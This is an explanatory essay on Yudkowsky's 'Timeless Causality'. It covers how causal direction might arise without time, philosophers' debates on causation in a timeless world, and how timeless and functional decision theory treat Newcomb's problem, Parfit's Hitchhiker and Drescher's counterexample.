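The first step holds because knowing the law doesn't help describe the initial state. The second holds because anyone who knows the law can calculate either state from the other, and the last holds because extra information never makes the shortest description longer. In their illustration, particles packed into a rectangular block, which takes only a few bits to describe, scatter across a grid. In the reversed history the scattered state comes first, and it shares information with the law because it is one of the rare scattered states that would evolve into a block under this law.

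The same idea can give a direction to a single deterministic relation. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let y = x². The density of y is then 1/(2√y), which is also the slope of √y, the function that recovers x from y. The distribution of y therefore contains information about the law, unlike the flat distribution of x. Janzing and colleagues average the logarithm of the slope over the data and choose the direction in which the result is negative. The average is about −0.31 from x to y and +0.31 from y to x, so by this rule x is the cause.

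This gives a bijective law a causal direction, which is what Yudkowsky was looking for. But the postulate applies to *initial* states, so it already assumes a direction. Without a clock, an analyst could check which end of a history is independent of the law and call that end the cause, but the law doesn't guarantee that either end is independent of it.

The method is also weak when applied to a whole universe. If the law is simple, "start here and take t steps" is a short description of any later state. After 10⁶¹ steps, stating t takes only about 200 bits, so the complexity of the universe would hardly have risen.

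Only an observer with an incomplete view sees large increases in entropy, and *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) shows how such a view can also produce causal arrows. It starts from the baker's map, which stretches a square sideways, cuts it in half and stacks the halves. If binary numbers x and y give a point's position in the square, each step moves the first digit of x to the front of y. For example, x = 0.1011 and y = 0.00 become x = 0.011 and y = 0.100. The map is deterministic, and moving the digit back undoes the step. But an observer who can see only the first few digits of x sees a new, unpredictable digit at each step.

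Ebtekar builds a grid of cells in which these digits serve as coin tosses. If the starting digits are suitably random, the grid's large-scale behaviour is exactly a random process, even though the underlying law is deterministic and reversible. Ebtekar proves that this process fits a Pearl-style causal graph in which every arrow points towards the future. A deterministic universe can therefore contain the kind of randomness that Yudkowsky's test requires, provided that the analyst's variables leave out the microscopic detail.

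The models are classical and run in discrete time steps, so they don't cover Barbour's static wavefunction. The direction still depends on a special state. If the points in the baker's map are spread smoothly at one moment, entropy tends towards its maximum both before and after that moment. Ebtekar argues, however, that the second law alone doesn't explain why people have records of past weather but not of future weather. If that's right, the entropy objection is correct about where the direction comes from, but the second law isn't the whole explanation.

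### Is this time under another name?

Yudkowsky keeps a directed order without a time coordinate, and whether that is still timeless depends on what time has to be.

In *From Timeless Physical Theory to Timelessness*, Baron, Evans and Miller (2010) ask this question of Barbour's work, and say he never specified what a universe would need to contain time. They find two theories in his work, which are timeless to different degrees. In his version of general relativity, arranging configurations so that neighbours match as closely as possible gives both their order and the distances between instants. Baron and colleagues conclude that time exists in that theory but isn't fundamental. In his quantum theory, each configuration has a probability, but no such procedure gives an order or distances. They argue that only this theory does away with time.

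Yudkowsky starts from quantum theory and adds an order. By Baron and colleagues' standard, that would restore part of what makes time real, though without durations. Someone who thinks "earlier" just means "on the side of the causes" could accept his whole account and describe it as a theory of what time consists of.

A similar dispute followed *Toward “timeless” continuous-time causal models*, which tried to extend the essay's approach to continuous processes. Its author replaced individual histories with a flow, which specifies how the system can move from every possible state. A commenter replied that following such a flow gives back ordinary histories, and that Barbour's real departure was to deny that a moment has a unique past or future. The author disowned the work a year later.

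Philosophers have also asked whether a timeless world could contain causes. Tallant's *Causation in a Timeless world?* sets out an argument by Sam Baron and Kristie Miller that it could. They imagine a world with a timeless quantum law and two entangled particles that always have opposite spins, the first spin-up and the second spin-down. If the first had not been spin-up, the second would not have been spin-down. Baron and Miller hold that this kind of dependence between distinct events is enough for causation.

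Tallant disagrees, and compares the particles to a red rod and a blue rod that are soldered end to end and spinning. If the red half were turning at a different speed, the blue half would be too, but nobody thinks one half's rotation causes the other's.

Baron and Miller might answer that the dependence between the rods comes from the soldering, and that a timeless world has no earlier event of that kind. Tallant therefore imagines a world that consists of a single instant of the spinning rod. This world has no history, but the dependence still holds and still isn't causation. He suggests that, in general, when a property of a whole system and the state of one part together fix the state of another part, the first part isn't a cause of the second. For instance, a coin that lies heads up must be tails down, but neither fact causes the other.

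This criticism is convincing. Even if it were wrong, the example would be of little use to Yudkowsky, because the dependence between the particles is symmetrical and so doesn't show which particle is the cause.

Tallant tentatively answers yes. He takes a series of instants with no temporal relations between them, orders them by entropy, and argues that what happens at one can still depend on what happens at another. In an earlier paper he had claimed that there would be the same dependences in such a world as in a world with time. Baron and Miller objected that if the two worlds have the same laws, time makes no physical difference, and if their laws differ, the dependences may differ too. Tallant now accepts that objection and claims only that *some* dependence would remain.

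Tallant's conclusion relies on the theory that causation is a kind of counterfactual dependence, which he assumes and doesn't defend. It also doesn't explain the direction of causation. Under a bijective law, a change at one instant requires changes on both sides of it, as with the lamps. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory Tallant uses, refused to count the past's dependence on the present as causal, a restriction that Tallant says Lewis imposed "somewhat by fiat". In a world without a past, this restriction can't be applied unless something else distinguishes the two sides, and Tallant offers only entropy.

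## What part does timeless causality play in timeless decision theory?

In "Timeless Physics", Yudkowsky recalls working out one of the essay's arguments, probably before he had read Barbour, while developing an unpublished theory of "Newcomblike problems". In these puzzles, someone predicts what a person will choose and usually acts on the prediction before the person chooses. The theory became timeless decision theory (TDT), which holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it carries out.

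The argument uses the example of a lamp that is off at 7:00, is switched on at 7:01, and is fully bright at 7:02. The lamp has changed, because its states at two times differ. But nobody has ever seen it both off and on at exactly 7:02, because a single moment has only one state. Similarly, someone who pays a credit card bill the day before it is due may feel that they have changed tomorrow, but only their forecast has changed, from expecting an interest charge at 1:00 to not expecting one at 1:02.

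### Control without change

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Control* (7 June 2008) uses this argument to explain how people can control a future that physics determines. Seen from outside time, the universe is a structure that includes both 7:00 and 7:30. Inside the structure, some moments come before others. The phrase "already determined" mixes the two views because it assigns a time to a fact about the whole structure.

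Yudkowsky suspects that people who use the phrase imagine Determinism as a scriptwriter. At 6:00 it writes down what someone will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether the lamp will be on at 7:02. In a causal graph of this story, Determinism has one arrow to the choice and another to the lamp, and no arrow connects the choice and the lamp. Intervening on the choice would not affect the lamp, so choosing would be pointless.

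In a less fanciful version, the past causes both the present and the future, and the present causes nothing. Yudkowsky objects that the past can't affect the future without going through the moments in between. He adds that nobody could compute the future from the past without also computing something exactly like the present. The first objection is enough to reject this version. The second is weaker, since astronomers can predict an eclipse fifty years ahead without working through every day until then.

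In the graph Yudkowsky prefers, the arrows run from each moment to its neighbours, so an intervention at 7:00 also changes 7:30. "If I hadn't dropped the glass, the water wouldn't have spilled" is therefore true of the graph, even though the universe contains only the drop and the spill. People's choices determine the future in this sense without changing it.

He makes the same point about the past. Suppose someone rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage at 6:30. By 7:30 the rescue is fixed, but nobody would say that the rescuer therefore had no choice and deserves no credit. It is hard to see, then, why a fixed future would rule out choice.

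This seems right, but it relies on the arrows pointing from 7:00 to 7:30, and Yudkowsky refers back to "Timeless Causality" for that direction. A reversible law doesn't supply it, and without it people would control their past as much as their future. Any problem the earlier essay has in finding the direction is therefore also a problem for this account of control.

### The crystal and the painting

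The last chapter of *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a longer version of this reasoning. Physicists ask students of relativity to picture space-time as a timeless crystal, but Yudkowsky thinks most people picture a painting instead. Adding a dab of paint to the Mona Lisa doesn't change the rest of the canvas, so someone with this picture in mind imagines changing one choice while the future stays the same. By that reasoning, the Allies would still have won the Second World War if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933.

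He also describes a world in which the painting would be a good model. An alien author writes a novel and has living people act it out, with hidden machinery to push events back towards the script. If Hitler refuses his part, the machinery changes his mind or replaces him with another German. Outcomes in that world would be independent of choices, but nobody has found such machinery in ours.

Yudkowsky says that when people act, they change a "future-in-isolation", which is what would happen to one part of the world if nothing outside interfered. The future-in-isolation of a rock rolling downhill is to reach the bottom, and someone who stops the rock changes that future. The universe as a whole has nothing outside it, so its future can't change in this way. He therefore wants decision theorists to say that a choice *determines* the outcome rather than changes it. He thinks the distinction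 matters because the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that the choice can't change what is in them.

### Newcomb's problem

In this puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised, a being called the Predictor offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only B. The Predictor has put the million in B only if it expected the player to take B alone. It has been right in all 1,000 games so far, and it leaves before the player chooses.

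Causal decision theory evaluates an action by intervening on the physical act, which leaves the contents of B the same whatever the player does. Suppose the Predictor has filled B on 63 of 100 occasions, and the player takes 63 per cent as the chance that it is full. Taking both boxes is then worth

0.63 × $1,001,000 + 0.37 × $1,000 = $631,000

and taking only B is worth 0.63 × $1,000,000 = $630,000. Both boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever the chance is. The player takes both, finds B empty and leaves with $1,000.

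TDT intervenes on the output of the player's computation instead. The Predictor's forecast depends on that output too, so the contents of B change along with the act:

| Method | Both boxes | Only box B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory, 63% chance that B is full | $631,000 | $630,000 |
| TDT, Predictor always right | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| TDT, Predictor right 999 times in 1,000 | $2,000 | $999,000 |

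TDT recommends taking only B even if the Predictor is much less reliable than this. If it is equally reliable for both kinds of player, it only has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Yudkowsky adds a third button to show that the causal theorist's forecast can do harm. It takes both boxes and also bets $100, at 5-for-1, that B is full. With a 63 per cent chance of collecting $500, the bet seems to be worth $215. A player who presses the button leaves with $900. (A player who knows in advance that they will take both boxes can avoid this, because they will expect B to be empty.)

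Causal decision theorists reply that the Predictor rewards irrational people. They say a proper test would have an outside force press the button without the Predictor's knowledge, and taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more. Yudkowsky accepts that no experiment can settle the matter, because the theories disagree about what would have followed from choices that nobody made.

### Why the graph needs a computation

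The argument for a computation node starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to compute 678 × 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both and knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but hasn't done the multiplication. The observer should think each answer has a 1/2 probability of appearing on each screen, but should also be sure that the screens will match, even though no signal can pass between the calculators in time.

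An ordinary causal graph can't represent the correlation between the two calculators' answers. Their common cause is the factory that made them, so once someone knows the complete state of both machines, their displays should be independent in the graph. If each display has a 1/2 chance of showing 669,186, the chance that both show it would then be 1/4, when it should be 1/2. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

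Yudkowsky used similar reasoning in 2008, when he argued that distant colonies with the same language must have a common source. But the calculator example also complicates that argument, because if two civilisations that had never been in contact built machines to multiply 678 by 987, we would expect their answers to match. Resemblance between unconnected regions is evidence of a shared past only if the regions couldn't have computed the same thing independently.

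A decision can work like the multiplication. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. The Predictor copies him at 7:00, lets the copy play the game, and fills box B if the copy takes only B. The real Andy chooses at 8:00. An observer who knows Andy's complete state at 7:00 but can't work out what he will do still expects him and the copy to choose alike. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's computation, with arrows to both choices.

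Yudkowsky points out that a causal decision theorist who watches other people play will happily infer what is in B from what they choose. The same theorist drops the connection when it is their own turn. TDT uses one graph for everybody. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), he writes its rule as a choice of the action A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(if this computation yielded A, then O)

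where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is how much the agent values each one.

Because of the arrows, TDT also doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In another of the 2010 paper's examples, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum therefore lowers the death rate in both groups, but an agent who chose actions for the good news they bring would avoid it. Under TDT, no arrow runs from the output of an agent's computation to the agent's genes, so the agent chews. The Predictor's forecast, like the gene, comes before the choice and correlates with it, but an arrow does run from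 the output to the forecast.

### What does the theory take from the essay?

TDT needs Pearl's causal graphs and a way to add computations to them. It doesn't need Barbour's timeless physics, and the 2010 paper's references don't include him. The paper's timeless crystal comes from relativity, which keeps a time coordinate. Someone who believes that time really flows could apply TDT unchanged.

"Timeless Causality" supplies the view that causal order need not be temporal order. In "Timeless Control", Yudkowsky goes further and leaves room for causes outside space-time, such as some reason why the laws of physics are what they are. The result of 678 × 987 is a little like such a cause because it has no date, so its causal arrows to the two screens run neither forwards nor backwards in time.

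However, these arrows differ in kind from those in the 2008 essay, which were meant to relate parts of the physical universe. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky warns readers not to imagine an abstract calculation reaching into the world. He claims only that *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a cause. If that is all the node means, TDT could be right even if a static universe contains no causes, and its success would not be evidence that such a universe does contain them.

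### Can an arrow point to the past?

In Newcomb's problem, the causal graph needs no arrow from the player's act back to the earlier prediction, because both result from the same computation. But an agent that follows TDT reasons as if its output settled an earlier event, even when it has already seen how that event turned out.

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds a selfish traveller dying of thirst in the desert. The driver is good at reading people and will help only if the traveller is going to pay $100 on reaching the city. Once there, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. A TDT agent pays anyway, because it calculates that if its output had been "refuse", the driver would have left it behind. It recomputes the driver's past decision in this way even though it knows it is safe in the city.

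Yudkowsky contrasts this with a causal decision theorist who can rewrite their way of reasoning at 7:00 a.m. They would adopt TDT for any prediction based on their reasoning after 7:00, since the rewrite could affect it, but keep their old theory for earlier predictions. They would then play two otherwise identical games differently if one prediction came before the rewrite and the other after. Yudkowsky wants to avoid this dependence on timing.

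An agent can also reach the same answer without a node for a computation. *Decision theory*, an online essay on how Pearl's graphs can represent choices, describes agents that intervene on their own "innards", the physical makeup that the Predictor scanned. Those innards cause both the forecast and the choice, so such an agent takes only B, and every arrow in the graph points from earlier to later. This solution is more conservative and seems adequate if the Predictor has examined the player. It wouldn't help with two agents who separately arrived at the same way of reasoning, since neither one's innards affect the other's.

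Yudkowsky argues for the computation node by elimination. The act and the forecast are correlated, even though neither causes the other and the agent may have inspected all their physical common causes. If the rules of causal graphs hold, they must share another cause that the agent hasn't observed, and the output of the computation is the obvious candidate. But he concedes that finding the real world's causal structure is as hard as building a general artificial intelligence, and TDT has no procedure for it.

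Even the direction of an arrow can be a matter of judgement. If the Predictor only approximates the player's reasoning, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the player's computation to the forecast, because a different player would have led to a different forecast, while tampering with the forecast would not have altered the player. He admits that this is "somewhat ad-hoc". His argument also assumes an answer about the effects of interventions, which the graph is supposed to provide.

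### Drescher's problem

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, showed how much depends on these judgements. In his version of the game both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor considers two statements:

- D: the player will take only B on seeing a million dollars in it.
- E: a certain digit of π, far beyond any that the player can calculate, is zero.

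The Predictor puts the million in B if exactly one of two statements is true: the player takes only B, or the digit is zero. Suppose the player sees the million and has been promised a billion dollars if the digit is zero. If the player takes only B, the digit must not be zero, and if the player takes both boxes, it must be zero. Yudkowsky had told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing an output for the second lets the agent infer something new about the first. By that definition the digit depends on the choice, so TDT recommends taking both boxes to win the billion.

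This is clearly a mistake, since nobody can choose the digits of π. The digit has a one-in-ten chance of being zero for every kind of player. Players who would take only B when they see the million find it there nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for those who would take both. If everyone takes both boxes when B is empty, the first group wins an average of $900,100 from the boxes and the second wins $101,000, while both have the same chance of the billion.

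Yudkowsky accepted the problem and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true, and draw arrows between them accordingly. The other, which he preferred, was to treat facts learned by observation differently from facts learned by mathematical reasoning. Seeing the money is the player's only evidence that exactly one of D and E is true, so the graph should have arrows from D and E to the contents of the box. An intervention on D then changes the contents but not E.

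Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. Someone who reads a proof off a computer screen has learned a mathematical fact by observation. The Predictor could also simulate the whole universe and report, as a theorem about the universe's laws and starting point, that box B contains the million. The player would then face the same problem with their eyes shut. He also asked what would prevent a graph of mathematical facts from containing loops, and whether causation between such facts made sense.

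Yudkowsky agreed that logic has no built-in direction, since "if not A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then A". He hoped for a neat set of rules for assigning one, but had only a proposal he called a bit ad hoc. He met a similar difficulty in 2008 with bijective laws, but physicists can get a direction from a low-entropy past. Mathematics has no past, so TDT needs another source of direction for its most distinctive arrows.

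### A different kind of "before"

Garrabrant has tried to find such a source. In an essay on these puzzles, he suggests that time is causality. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 view, but Garrabrant wants to save the concept of time, while Yudkowsky wanted to remove it from physics. Decision problems seem to put loops in time. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the player does better by treating the choice as coming before the box is filled, although physically the box is filled first.

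In a harder case, two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperate, and each one's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by distinguishing a rough version of an event from the detailed one. A rough model of the player's choice comes first, then the filling of the box, and finally the physical act in full detail. Similarly, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the two programs run.

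Pearl's graphs handle this badly. The detailed version of an event determines the rough one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to rough, and Garrabrant needs the reverse. Garrabrant developed finite factored sets as an alternative meant to cope better with abstraction and with variables that determine one another. They cover every way of grouping the possibilities, whereas Pearl starts from a given list of variables. One variable comes before another if the basic factors needed to fix the first are only some of those needed to fix the second. With two independent coin tosses, how the first coin landed depends on one toss and how both landed depends on two, so the less detailed variable comes first, as Garrabrant wants.

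This defines "before" without referring to a clock. It doesn't yet show how an agent could find the right factors for its own decision, and Garrabrant left open where this logical time comes from.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed TDT into functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent asks what would follow if the mathematical function behind its decision had a different output. FDT therefore still requires an account of what depends on that function.

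The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the reason for wanting such a theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he considers Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where taking both is certain to pay $1,000 more. People who take one box mostly end up richer, but he regards their choice as irrational. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it turns out for the people who have it, whereas he judges the choice by what it can still cause once the player has seen the money. They disagree about what to hold fixed, and timeless physics can't settle that, because a static universe contains only the choice the player actually makes.

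*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers a critic who asks when a correlation counts as a prediction. In the critic's example, some physical condition S tends to make people take only box B and also affects whether there is money in it. The critic expects FDT to recommend taking both boxes, and the paper agrees, because the money and the choice don't depend on the same function. The critic then supposes that another agent looks at S, predicts the choice from it and fills the box accordingly. By the paper's principle, FDT should still recommend taking both boxes unless the agent's prediction also depends on the player's function.

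It can be hard to tell whether it does. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky allows a predictor to take shortcuts, as the schoolboy Gauss did when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A predictor might start by looking only at S and then take more and more of the player's reasoning into account. At some point FDT's advice would have to switch from taking both boxes to taking one. We couldn't locate that point from the order of events, because the prediction would come before the choice in every case.
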